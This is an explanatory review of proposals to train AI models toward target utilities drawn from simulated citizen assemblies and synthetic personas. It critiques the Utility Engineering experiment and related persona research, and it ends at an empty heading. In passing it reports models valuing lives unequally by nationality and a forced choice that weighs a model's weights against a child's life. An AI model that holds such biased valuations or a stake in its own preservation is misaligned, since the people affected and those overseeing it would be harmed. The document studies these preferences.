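# Simulated citizen assemblies and synthetic populations as sources of target utilities for AI models

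## What is a target utility, and why take one from simulated citizens?

A large language model will usually answer if asked which of two events it would prefer. Across many such questions, current models' answers are consistent enough that some researchers treat them as preferences. A target utility is the set of preferences over outcomes that a developer trains a model to adopt instead. One proposal is to derive this set from simulated citizens. The developer has each language model answer as a particular citizen, collects their votes on thousands of choices, and trains another model on the totals.

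### From single choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the proposal, derives utilities from forced choices. The model is shown two short descriptions, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed to answer only A or B. One choice is between saving an OpenAI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from permanent deletion and saving a child from terminal illness. The 500 outcomes range from the gift of a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty.

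A single answer is weak evidence of a model's preference. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and some models lean towards whichever option carries a certain letter. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask each question repeatedly, ten times in most of their experiments, and also swap the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was listed there, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Across both orders, those answers split evenly between the two outcomes, which fairly reflects the model's indifference.

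The result is a proportion for every pair. For example, the model might choose one outcome over the other in 84 of 100 answers. But 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to read in a table. A utility is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the model prefers more often. Mazeika and colleagues calculate these numbers from the proportions using a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone.

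The model treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx². The mean is the figure that people quote as "the utility". The variance captures how unsettled the preference is. In each comparison the model imagines one draw for x and an independent draw for y, and the higher draw wins. The difference between two such draws also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², so that

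P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below t. When the means are equal, the result is Φ(0), which is 0.5.

In an invented example, x is the fall in poverty, with μx = 1.2 and σx = 0.6, and y is the kayak, with μy = 0.2 and σy = 0.8. The square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability that the language model picks the fall in poverty is Φ(1.0), about 0.84. Doubling both σ values raises the square root to 2 and lowers the probability to Φ(0.5), about 0.69, because the preference is noisier although the means are the same. If a third outcome z has μz = −0.3 and σz = 0.8, the formula with the original σx gives Φ(1.5), about 0.93, for x over z, even if nobody has ever asked the model to compare them.

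In practice, the researcher starts with the observed proportions and searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce them. These values also predict choices between pairs the researcher never asked about, so it is enough to query a fraction of the pairs, choosing those whose utilities look closest. The researcher can also hold back some answers to test the fit. On this test, the fit improves as AI models get larger, and for the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x). These results are the main evidence that the models have anything that can be called a preference.

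These utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean, or multiplying every mean and every σ by 3, changes none of the probabilities. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) therefore rescales each set of utilities before comparing them. A utility of 2.0 from one fit is not directly comparable to a 2.0 from another, so the utilities of several citizens cannot simply be added up.

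Researchers disagree about how much such numbers reveal about a model. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or placed them inside software logs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context in which it is working. Findings also differ on whether utilities match behaviour. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models in *Utility Engineering* named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. It seems safest to treat a utility as a summary of how a model answers one kind of question, and to leave open how much it influences anything else the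 model does.

### Why a change of preferences needs a target

Some results of these fits are alarming. Mazeika and colleagues found that the answers of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably nobody at OpenAI chose that rate. A developer who sees it will want to change it, and the usual way is to train the model further.

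A base model is a network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and good replies, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing it. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Fine-tuning on preferences requires a target answer for every question in the set. The measured utilities give the model's present figure, say 84%, but don't help the developer decide whether it should be 50% or 99%. A target utility also has to cover every outcome on the list. A principle such as "all lives count equally" settles the exchange rate between lives in different countries, but it doesn't determine whether a national carbon tax is better or worse than a two-point rise in interest rates, and both are on the list.

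The developer can write its own target, which is quick and consistent but installs the opinions of a few employees. It can pay raters to judge answers, as AI companies have long done when they train assistants, but the target then reflects the values of whoever took the job. It can survey a representative sample, convene a citizens' assembly, or ask members of the public for principles and compile them into a collective constitution, though somebody must still turn those principles into answers. It can also have a language model simulate any of these people. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly and fine-tuned a small model on its votes. They chose an assembly because, they say, assemblies are designed to yield "balanced and ethically informed consensus". Real assemblies earned that reputation through a particular procedure.

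### What a real assembly does

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people whom a public authority selects by lot to work through a policy question and recommend an answer. The first met in British Columbia in 2004 to consider a new electoral system. The OECD's 2020 report *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* is the fullest comparison of such bodies, covering close to 300 processes.

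The OECD's toolbox for organisers describes a two-step lottery for selecting members. The authority invites people at random, then draws members by lot from those who volunteer, so that the group broadly matches the population. Organisers typically post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of the 2020 report, Česnulaitytė describes how members then learn about the issue. Experts, interest groups and people affected by it present their views and take questions, and members can ask for further witnesses if they think something is missing. Members then weigh options and trade-offs and draft recommendations together, while trained facilitators make sure everyone gets to speak. At the end they vote, usually by majority. The authority receives a detailed report, often with a minority report attached, and is expected to reply.

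Citizens' assemblies are slow. The six in Česnulaitytė's data, which run to 2019, averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings spread over 47 weeks. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 covered only five subjects, including abortion, on which its recommendation led to a referendum.

An opinion poll has only one of these stages, the sample. Respondents answer alone, from what they already think, and some will not have thought about the matter before. A deliberative poll lies between the two. In the design that *Deliberative polling* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007) describes, a random sample answers a questionnaire, receives briefing material that sets out the arguments on each side, talks in small moderated groups, questions experts and politicians, and then answers the same questions again. The second set of answers is meant to show what the public would think if it knew much more and had discussed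 the matter with a wider range of people. By Česnulaitytė's count, deliberative polls have 226 participants and last 1.6 days on average. South Korea's government convened 471 citizens for three days in this way in 2017 to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, and it followed their conclusion.

Both kinds of poll produce percentages on questions the organisers wrote, while an assembly produces text its members wrote. A developer looking for training labels needs percentages, so the deliberative poll is the closer fit, and it is a little odd that the proposal borrowed the assembly's name. The OECD report finds deliberative processes well suited to dilemmas of value and problems with trade-offs. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), a forum essay, similarly argues that assemblies should articulate values and acceptable levels of risk and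 leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists. By these criteria, a carbon tax is a suitable topic for an assembly and a kayak is not.

### What simulation offers, and what it replaces

Advocates of simulated respondents most readily cite cost, as *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) did when the method was new. Česnulaitytė, in *Key trends*, puts the average price of a citizens' assembly at about €1.82 million. But a citizens' jury, a smaller group of some 34 people meeting for about four days, costs around €67,000, and a large AI company could afford either.

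The better argument for simulating citizens is the number of questions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), a study of one subject area, compared 144 scenarios, which makes 10,296 pairs, and put each pair to a model ten times, all in early December 2025. A person who judged each pair once, at one minute per pair, would need about 172 hours, or 21 eight-hour working days. That is longer than the average assembly sits, even without time for discussion. A survey could divide the pairs among its respondents, but if each person judged 50 pairs and each pair needed 100 answers, it would take about 20,600 people. That is feasible once, but hard to repeat whenever the developer rewords a question or adds an outcome. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of real users, argues more generally that human attention limits how many people can take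 part.

Another argument for simulation is that it can avoid a fault of real assemblies. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) repeats the old criticism that discussion among people reproduces differences of power and status, which favors confident and well-placed speakers. A simulation can give every participant's views equal consideration, but whether those are the right views depends on what stands in for the real participants.

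The simulation replaces each person with a persona, which is a description such as "a 54-year-old bus driver in Ohio who votes Republican". A language model receives this description with an instruction to answer as that person would. A model answering under one persona is a synthetic citizen, and many of them form a synthetic public. Argyle and colleagues introduced the use of synthetic citizens in place of survey respondents in *Out of One, Many* (2022) and called it silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, short first-person life stories with demographic details and found that its answers on American politics corresponded strongly to those of matching human groups. They used the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and circumstances in the synthetic sample mirror those in the human one. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon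 sampling* (2026), which tested the newer GPT-5.4, still advises using the method "only with great caution".

A persona changes a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation between Sanders and Donald Trump was only 0.13. But politicians are easier to simulate than the bus driver, because the training text is full of their speeches and votes and has no such record of him. His description also fits thousands of real people who disagree with one another. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies whose results on silicon samples are mixed.

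Most simulated assemblies also leave out the discussion. Each synthetic citizen reads a question and votes without encountering another citizen or a witness, which makes the exercise an opinion poll. The model is prompted to give the bus driver's current opinion, not the one he would hold after 19 days of evidence and argument, so his learning is still missing even if the model has read more briefing material than any assembly could. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) starts from the premise that deliberation does more than add up what citizens already think. If that is right, a better poll of synthetic citizens gets no closer to an assembly's answer.

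If 67 of 100 synthetic citizens choose the carbon tax over the rise in interest rates, the result is a vote share of 0.67, which the developer can use directly as a training label. The model being trained, called the student to distinguish it from the simulator that played the citizens, then learns to pick the tax about two times in three. In the Thurstonian model of a single chooser, a probability of 0.67 describes someone who wavers, but in a public it may describe 67 people who are sure they prefer the tax and 33 who are just as sure they prefer the rate rise. The label is the same in both cases, whereas a real assembly that split this way could attach a minority report.

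## How was a simulated assembly used to retrain a model, and what did it show?

Mazeika and colleagues trained a student model on vote shares of this kind. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose 8 billion weights Meta publishes, and the simulator was Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion weights. The student chose the same outcome as the simulated assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% after. It clearly learned most of the target preferences, but whether those preferences were good ones depends on how the simulator produced the votes.

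### The questions

The experiment used 373 outcomes, fewer than the 500 in the paper's main tests. The 373 outcomes make 69,378 possible pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues sampled a fraction of these to get 12,746 questions. They trained the student on 10,196 questions and held back the other 2,550 for the test.

The 12,746 questions are almost certainly 6,373 pairs of outcomes, each asked in both orders. The paper's default is to sample 2N log₂N pairs for N outcomes, which gives 6,373 pairs for 373 outcomes.

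Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether they divided the pairs or the individual questions between training and test. If they divided the pairs, every test pair was new to the student. If they divided the questions at random, about four in five test questions had a mirror image in the training set, with the same two outcomes in the opposite order, and the student could do well partly from memory.

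Either way, the student had already seen every outcome in training, each in about 55 questions on average, so the test consists of new comparisons between familiar outcomes (or old comparisons with the options reversed). A student that had learned a single ranking of the 373 outcomes would pass. The result therefore shows that the student did more than memorise separate answers, but this is weaker than the claim by Mazeika and colleagues in their abstract that the method "generalizes to new scenarios", which a reader could easily take to mean outcomes that never appeared in training.

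### The citizens

Mazeika and colleagues based their simulated citizens on the 2023 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The Bureau publishes part of it as microdata, which gives one anonymous record per person instead of totals. The profiles contain age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. Because each profile comes from a real person's record, its details fit together realistically. Drawing age and occupation separately would sometimes produce implausible combinations, such as a 19-year-old surgeon.

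The census profiles did not include party, so Mazeika and colleagues randomly made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. Nobody was an independent, although a large share of Americans describe themselves that way. Party was also unrelated to the rest of the profile, so a farmer in Wyoming was as likely to be a Democrat as a social worker in Massachusetts. Mazeika and colleagues write that the census profiles make the assembly "demographically representative". That is fair for the seven census attributes but not for party, which probably matters more than marital status to a vote on a carbon tax.

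The simulator received each profile with instructions to take into account "personal biases and beliefs consistent with your profile" and to speak with a fitting accent, though the accent could have made little difference because the answer was a single letter. The instructions also included a line for each party: "do not assume far left ideologies" for Democrats and "do not assume moderate ideologies" for Republicans.

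One of these lines removes the left edge of the Democratic party, and the other removes the centre of the Republican party. If the simulator follows both, the assembly's average, and with it the political centre of the target, moves to the right of where even-handed instructions would put it. Mazeika and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have been correcting a simulator that played Democrats as too radical and Republicans as too mild. Such a correction could be justified, but they cite no survey that would show how large it should be.

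### Six votes per question

Mazeika and colleagues drew a fresh panel of six citizens for each question, so no single assembly answered the whole list. The 12,746 panels cast 76,476 votes, and no citizen heard from any other. Because the panel changed with every question, nobody can fit a utility to an individual citizen or check whether that citizen's preferences were consistent.

Panels of six are often politically unbalanced. If each citizen's party is an independent coin flip, as the description implies, only 31% of panels would have three Democrats and three Republicans. On 22% of panels, one party would hold at least five seats. About 400 of the 12,746 panels would contain a single party.

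The vote share can take only seven values, from 0 out of 6 to 6 out of 6, and it is a noisy estimate of what the whole simulated population would choose. Suppose the simulator could play every American, and 60% of them favoured option A. The probability that exactly k of six random citizens vote for A is

C(6, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁶⁻ᵏ

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to pick k citizens out of six. Adding the probabilities for four, five and six votes gives 0.311 + 0.187 + 0.047, or about 54%. That is how often the panel has the right majority. It ties 28% of the time and has the wrong majority 18% of the time. The same sum for other populations gives:

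| Support for A in the simulated population | Right majority | Tie | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| 70% | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| 80% | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 90% | 98% | 1% | 0.1% |

So six votes are enough to identify the majority when nearly everybody agrees, but identifying it 95% of the time on a question that splits 60–40 takes about 65 citizens.

The noise harms training less than you might expect from the table. An outcome that appears in 55 training questions is judged in about 330 votes, and if the student learns something like one ranking of all the outcomes, errors on single questions partly cancel. It is therefore defensible to spread a fixed number of votes over many questions, with few votes on each.

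The noise matters more in the test, which compares each of the student's answers with the majority of a single panel. A student that always chose the simulated population's true majority would still match only 75% of the panels that didn't tie if the population always split 60–40, and 91% if it always split 70–30. The real student scored 90.6%, so many of the test questions must have been fairly one-sided (unless mirror images in the training set had already revealed the panels' votes). That is not surprising, since the outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid strike. But it makes the 90.6% figure least informative about close questions, where a developer most needs to know what the public thinks. Mazeika and colleagues also don't say how the test handles 3–3 ties.

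### How the training worked

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Mazeika and colleagues added two losses together. The utility loss pulls the student's answers towards the vote shares. For one question it is

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

where p is the share of citizens who voted for A, and P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the student answers "A" or "B". Suppose four of six citizens chose the carbon tax, so that p is 0.67. A student that picks the tax with probability 0.67 has a loss of 0.64. One that picks it with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.84, and one that picks it half the time has a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest when the student's probability equals the vote share, so the training rewards an accurate copy of the split and makes overconfidence costly. Other aggregation rules would produce different targets from the same votes.

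Training on nothing but A-or-B questions can spoil a model for other work. The preservation loss is there to prevent this. For a piece of ordinary text x, it is

Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h⁰ₗ(x)‖²

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, as it processes text. The student's hidden state at layer l is hₗ(x), and h⁰ₗ(x) is that of the original model before retraining. The loss adds up the squared differences over all layers, so it grows as the student's processing of x differs more from the original's. The texts come from Magpie-Pro, a collection of general requests and replies. Mazeika and colleagues also froze the last part of the network, which turns hidden states into scores for words, and went through the training questions twice. They report that the combination preserved the model's performance, but they give no figures.

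The preservation loss trains the student to handle everyday requests much as it did before, so it may confine the new preferences to questions that offer an option A and an option B. A developer who wants the target utilities to shape everything the model does would need to check for this.

### What changed in the student

The rise from 73.2% to 90.6% is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is roughly two points on either percentage. Across the 2,550 questions, disagreements with the assembly fell from about 680 to about 240. Mazeika and colleagues report results for only one student model.

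The test votes came from the same simulator as the training votes, under the same instructions and with the same coin flips for party. If Llama-3.3-70B gives the wrong preferences for bus drivers in Ohio, a student model that copies the mistake scores higher. No real person answered any of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues confirm this in the checklist for the later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 with the same design and numbers: "No human subjects were used." The 90.6% therefore measures how well one Llama model copied another, and how well either matches Americans is unknown.

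It is also unclear how much the personas contributed. The obvious control is to ask Llama-3.3-70B the same questions without a persona and measure how often its answers match the assembly's majority, but Mazeika and colleagues report no such comparison. In other experiments, they found that larger models have similar utilities, so much of the agreement might remain without the personas. In that case, the student would mainly have learned to answer like a larger Llama model. This risk is greater when the simulator and student belong to the same model family.

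#### Open-ended answers

Mazeika and colleagues also measured utility maximisation, the share of open-ended questions on which a model's answer is its own highest-utility option. The student's score fell from 36.6% before training to 30.0% after. They describe this as "mostly preserved", although the score was already low and fell by nearly a fifth.

One explanation for the fall is that training changed the A-or-B answers more than the open-ended ones, making the two less consistent with each other. The preservation loss would make that more likely. But the two percentages aren't enough to tell whether this explanation is right, because they don't show whether any particular open-ended answer moved towards the assembly's view. Finding out would require scoring the open-ended answers against the target itself.

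*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives further reason to doubt that new utilities would change how a model works. It offered seven newer models outcomes they ranked high or low as a reward for good writing. A panel of judge models preferred the work done for high-ranked outcomes only 51.2% of the time. Directly asking for more effort, however, improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

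#### The political plot

The claim that attracted most attention is that the simulated assembly reduced political bias. The evidence is a plot comparing several language models with simulated politicians. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, to each model and politician, giving each a list of 150 numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these lists differ most. That direction accounts for 74.0% of the variation and runs from the political left to the right. Most of the language models are close together on the plot. The retrained student is apart from them, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that its bias is "visibly reduced".

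The paper gives no figure for the reduction in bias, and its plot doesn't mark where bias would be zero. Llama-3.3-70B also played the politicians on the plot, so they are not independent reference points. The middle of the plot therefore depends on how that model simulates Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump.

The design itself also produced some movement towards that middle. When one simulator plays every member of an assembly that is half Democrats and half Republicans, the vote shares will tend to fall between the simulator's portrayals of the two parties. A student model trained on those shares ends up between the two portrayals as well. The plot is still the best sign that the training had an effect beyond the test questions, provided that the 150 proposals were not among the 373 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether they overlapped.

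#### Exchange rates between lives

The diagram that introduces the method shows an exchange rate changing from one American life for five Norwegian lives to one for one. Unequal rates like the first are the strongest argument for changing a model's preferences, but the results don't include an exchange rate for the retrained student.

This assembly might not value all lives equally either. Every member is an American instructed to take personal biases into account, and a majority might well vote to save Americans first. Copying their votes faithfully would then replace one unequal rate with another, and a developer who wanted equality would have to write it into the target directly.

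### An assembly in name

The same diagram labels the voting stage "Collect Preferences & Reach Consensus". The simulation collected preferences but didn't reach consensus, because this assembly, like most simulated ones, had no discussion. Mazeika and colleagues argue that assemblies reduce bias and polarisation by design, since every participant can contribute, but that argument is about real assemblies and doesn't apply to a series of six-person straw polls.

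The citizens were simulated, which is easy to miss. The abstract refers to "a citizen assembly" without mentioning simulation. The Center for AI Safety, where many of the paper's authors work, summarized the paper in AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*. That summary describes the assembly as "a representative group of individuals". Someone who read only the abstract and the summary would probably conclude that a sample of Americans had approved the new preferences.

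The body of the paper is more careful, describing the assembly as simulated and the fine-tuning as a simple baseline. The NeurIPS version by Mazeika and colleagues adds a limitations section that says language models were "stand-ins for human participants" and calls the experiments proof-of-concept demonstrations. Its statement on wider impact also acknowledges the assembly's demographic and cultural limits. As a proof of concept, the experiment shows that a developer can write down a target as thousands of vote shares and move a small model most of the way to it. The procedure would work equally well with real people's votes or invented ones.

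### PERSONA and later work

A year earlier, in *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 personas from the same kind of US census microdata. They wanted to test whether a model can adapt to users who disagree, a problem known as pluralistic alignment. They argued that existing training methods fit a model to one "representative" user and so favour majority opinions.

Their profiles were much more detailed than those of the simulated assembly. They started with a few census attributes and used GPT-4 to discard the combinations that made no sense, about 8.5%. They then added scores on five standard personality traits, using the frequencies from a published questionnaire, along with values and quirks from a list they compiled by hand. GPT-4 wrote the remaining, more open-ended details, such as lifestyle.

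The questions came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and real people around the world. Of its 8,011 prompts, Castricato and colleagues kept the 3,868 that were long enough, contained a question mark and were classified as controversial by GPT-4. They matched prompts to personas at random so that a model couldn't learn which groups tend to raise which subjects.

GPT-4 created each preference pair by answering a question without a persona, then rewriting the answer to suit a particular persona. The persona was assumed to prefer the rewrite. When GPT-4 played the persona and judged the two answers, it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. The dataset has 200 pairs for each of 1,586 personas, or 317,200 in total, half for training and half for testing.

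GPT-4 thus wrote both answers and judged between them, so the 96% is mainly evidence that it could recognise its own adjustments. Castricato and colleagues did check the models' answers against people's, which was never done for the simulated assembly. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and gave each of them one of 20 personas and ten questions. They compared the participants' answers with the models' using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement.

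But the participants, like GPT-4, were imitating the persona rather than answering for themselves. If a volunteer and GPT-4 both guess that a 54-year-old bus driver would dislike an answer, they may share an accurate picture of bus drivers or a stereotype. Finding out which would require answers from real bus drivers.

The two projects also handle disagreement differently. In PERSONA, every preference stays attached to the persona that holds it, so a model can learn to answer the driver one way and his daughter another. Castricato and colleagues cite theoretical work concluding that no single model can satisfy groups with conflicting preferences. The simulated assembly pools its citizens' preferences into one number per question and discards their profiles. A developer who needs a single target utility has to combine preferences somehow, but the student model then cannot learn who wanted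 what.

Later research has tested parts of the 2025 experiment. The measurement of utilities has held up well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the utilities of the seven models, all newer than the Llamas, correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) addressed the quality of the stand-ins by fine-tuning language models to represent people in a group decision, instead of relying on a prompt. It judged the results by another model's estimate of how much each person would gain, and left validation by humans to future work. By September 2026, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* had compared simulated citizens with the participants in a real deliberative poll, a kind of test that the retrained Llama never underwent.

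## What does a model need to be told to answer as a citizen?

The simulator in the 2025 experiment received seven census facts and a political party for each citizen. Other projects supply anything from a single attribute to a page of life story. Extra detail makes a synthetic citizen seem more believable, but in several controlled tests it didn't make the answers more like those of real people. Facts closely related to the question do help, though they may already contain much of the answer.

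A persona can be written in the second person ("You are 54 years old"), in the first person, or as an interview in which the citizen has already stated their age and job. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) uses all three formats. One of its instructions, borrowed from earlier research, tells the model that others will read its choice and that it should convince them the choice fits the persona. This seems risky because a stereotype is more convincing than an atypical opinion, and real groups contain many atypical opinions.

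### Whole records and separate draws

The simulated assembly's profiles came from whole census records. But census offices mostly publish totals, and anyone who builds personas from totals alone has to draw each attribute separately.

An invented town has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 are under 22 and 200 earn more than $150,000. If each persona's age and income are drawn separately, about 20 of 1,000 personas (10% × 20% = 2%) will be under 22 and earn more than $150,000.

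| Combination | Real town | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Under 22, earns over $150,000 | 0 | 20 |
| Rural, earns over $150,000 | 40 | 100 |
| Urban, earns over $150,000 | 160 | 100 |

Each attribute has the right total in both columns. The 20 rich youngsters are easy to spot and delete. The 60 surplus high earners in the countryside are a harder problem, because each is believable and only their number is wrong. If income and region both affect opinions on a carbon tax, the vote share will be wrong too.

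Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 discard personas with absurd combinations of traits, but *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such filtering doesn't make the remaining combinations occur in the same proportions as in reality.

Whole records contain only answers to the survey's questions. The census survey had no question about party, so party in the simulated assembly was assigned by coin flip. Election surveys do cover party. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) takes its persona variables from the 2020 American National Election Studies, which recorded party and ideology on seven-point scales, along with race, age and church attendance. However, that survey has only thousands of respondents, while the census survey has millions.

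Nemotron-Personas, a family of datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA, lies between the two methods. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes generating a million American records with a probabilistic graphical model, which can make the draw for one attribute depend on the values of others, so that marital status, for example, changes realistically with age. But the graphical model encodes only selected combinations. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) reports that the Korean version, according to its documentation, treats some attributes as independent, partly because public data are limited. The paper also cites an earlier audit, which found that the Korean version could match official totals without matching official combinations. A language model then writes a fluent description of each person, which makes such errors harder to notice.

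### Demographic facts

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested the layers of a persona one at a time. It put eight policy questions to GPT-6-sol and compared the percentages with those in two Korean national surveys. With no persona, the average gap was 41 percentage points. Telling the model that it was a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39 points, and adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. With the full Nemotron narrative, the gap was 31 points.

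So demographic facts account for nearly all of the improvement. But the model was very inaccurate without a persona, because it gave almost the same answer every time on most questions, while the real surveys were fairly evenly split. Guessing 50% for all eight questions would have given an average gap of about 9 points.

Demographic facts helped even less in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (February 2026). Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues gave two models personas of Americans who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona contained up to eight of the respondent's attributes, and the researchers compared the models' answers to 31 questions with the respondent's own. Llama-2-13B matched 37.0% of the answers without a persona and 36.6% with one. Qwen3-4B matched 39.1% without a persona and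 39.8% with one. Random guessing would have matched 27.3%.

The paper's abstract says that personas "in many cases" significantly degrade performance, but neither overall change is statistically significant. There is better evidence that personas shifted errors from some groups to others. Llama's match rate rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people on low incomes and fell from 39.2% to 30.6% for people who had never had a job. The largest shifts tended to occur in small groups, where estimates are unstable. Both models are also small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023, so the test is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would perform with the same eight facts.

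### Facts chosen for the question

Perhaps eight standard attributes are the wrong ones for many questions. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by building a different persona for every question. Each persona contained five facts about a real respondent, taken from that person's other answers in the same survey. The tests used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six open models with 3 to 70 billion weights.

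For each survey they picked the ten questions on which respondents disagreed least and the ten on which they disagreed most. When the possible answers had no natural order, they measured disagreement with normalised entropy:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ n

Here pᵢ is the share of respondents who gave answer i, and n is the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no question that splits 50–50 scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47 and a unanimous answer scores 0.

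The simplest method, taking the five variables most strongly correlated with the question, produced the best personas. Letting the model choose the five facts gave worse results, though still better than using no persona. The models' choices also varied between runs. The largest Llama model picked the same fact as the most important in 58% of runs, and the smaller ones were less consistent.

Personas also worked better on contested questions than on those where nearly everybody agreed, while the reverse was true without a persona. Fröhling and colleagues expected this because a model's default answer tends towards the majority view, which is nearly right when the public is nearly unanimous. The personas' better results on contested questions are encouraging for simulated assemblies, since a developer most needs citizens for those questions. However, the study didn't test personas made from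 five randomly chosen facts, so it can't show how much of the benefit over no persona came from the choice of facts.

To find the facts most correlated with a question, the developer also needs real people's answers to that question or a similar one. No survey provides such answers for 373 outcomes that include a kayak and an asteroid strike.

### When the persona contains the answer

The facts most correlated with an opinion are often other opinions. In the German part of the World Values Survey, 203 of the 348 variables are attitudes and 31 are sociodemographic. Fröhling and colleagues removed duplicates of the question they wanted to predict, but opinions on related subjects could remain. They didn't examine which facts their methods selected.

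Earlier research that Fröhling and colleagues review also supports telling the model about a person's attitudes. Giorgi and colleagues (2024) found that political ideology had the most influence on what personas wrote and gender the least. Hwang and colleagues (2023) found that people with the same demographics agreed with one another only moderately. Three relevant past opinions predicted a person's answers about as well as demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined.

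*PHORECAST* (2025) trained a Llama model to predict how individuals respond to public health messages. Demographics alone gave an accuracy of 74.9%, and personality alone gave 77.7%. The person's own reactions to the same message, such as how harmful or worrying they found its subject, raised the score to 95% when answers within two points counted as correct. If someone has already said that smoking worries them, the model has most of the information it needs to predict their opinion of an anti-smoking poster.

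Knowing a citizen's party similarly helps predict their answers to political questions. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a carbon tax, and the two parties are equally large. The rule "Democrats say yes, Republicans say no" is then right for 85% of people, and it requires no language model. A simulator that is given each citizen's party and scores 85% is no more accurate than the rule. A past vote is an even stronger hint. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) can include a persona's 2020 vote as a separate layer from party and from hostility to the other side.

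Some researchers therefore leave political attitudes out. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) excludes ideology and ratings of candidates from its voter profiles because they "directly encode or are strongly associated with political preference". *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study of Czech elections, includes interest in politics but deliberately omits opinions on NATO and the war in Ukraine. Omitting such attitudes makes for a fairer test of what the model knows about society.

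A developer who only wants accurate votes has less reason to be so strict. Party shapes what people think, so a synthetic public without it would be missing something important. But the developer should compare the simulator with a simple statistical prediction from the same facts. They should also expect party to help mainly on questions that divide the parties, such as a carbon tax, and very little on a question about a kayak. To add attitudes that cover the remaining questions, the developer would have to ask real people about them, which is the work that simulation was supposed to save.

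Attitudes don't always help most, either. *PrivacySIM* (2026) simulated how people act when their privacy is at stake. Attitudes to privacy were not the best predictor on average, and the best model was only 40.4% accurate. *ExpertIVS* (2026) tested written summaries of a person's values. Demographics added little when the summary covered the question's subject, but they helped the model guess when it didn't. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that personas with the same number of attributes could differ widely in accuracy, and that a persona that worked in one domain didn't reliably work in another.

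### When a model writes the persona

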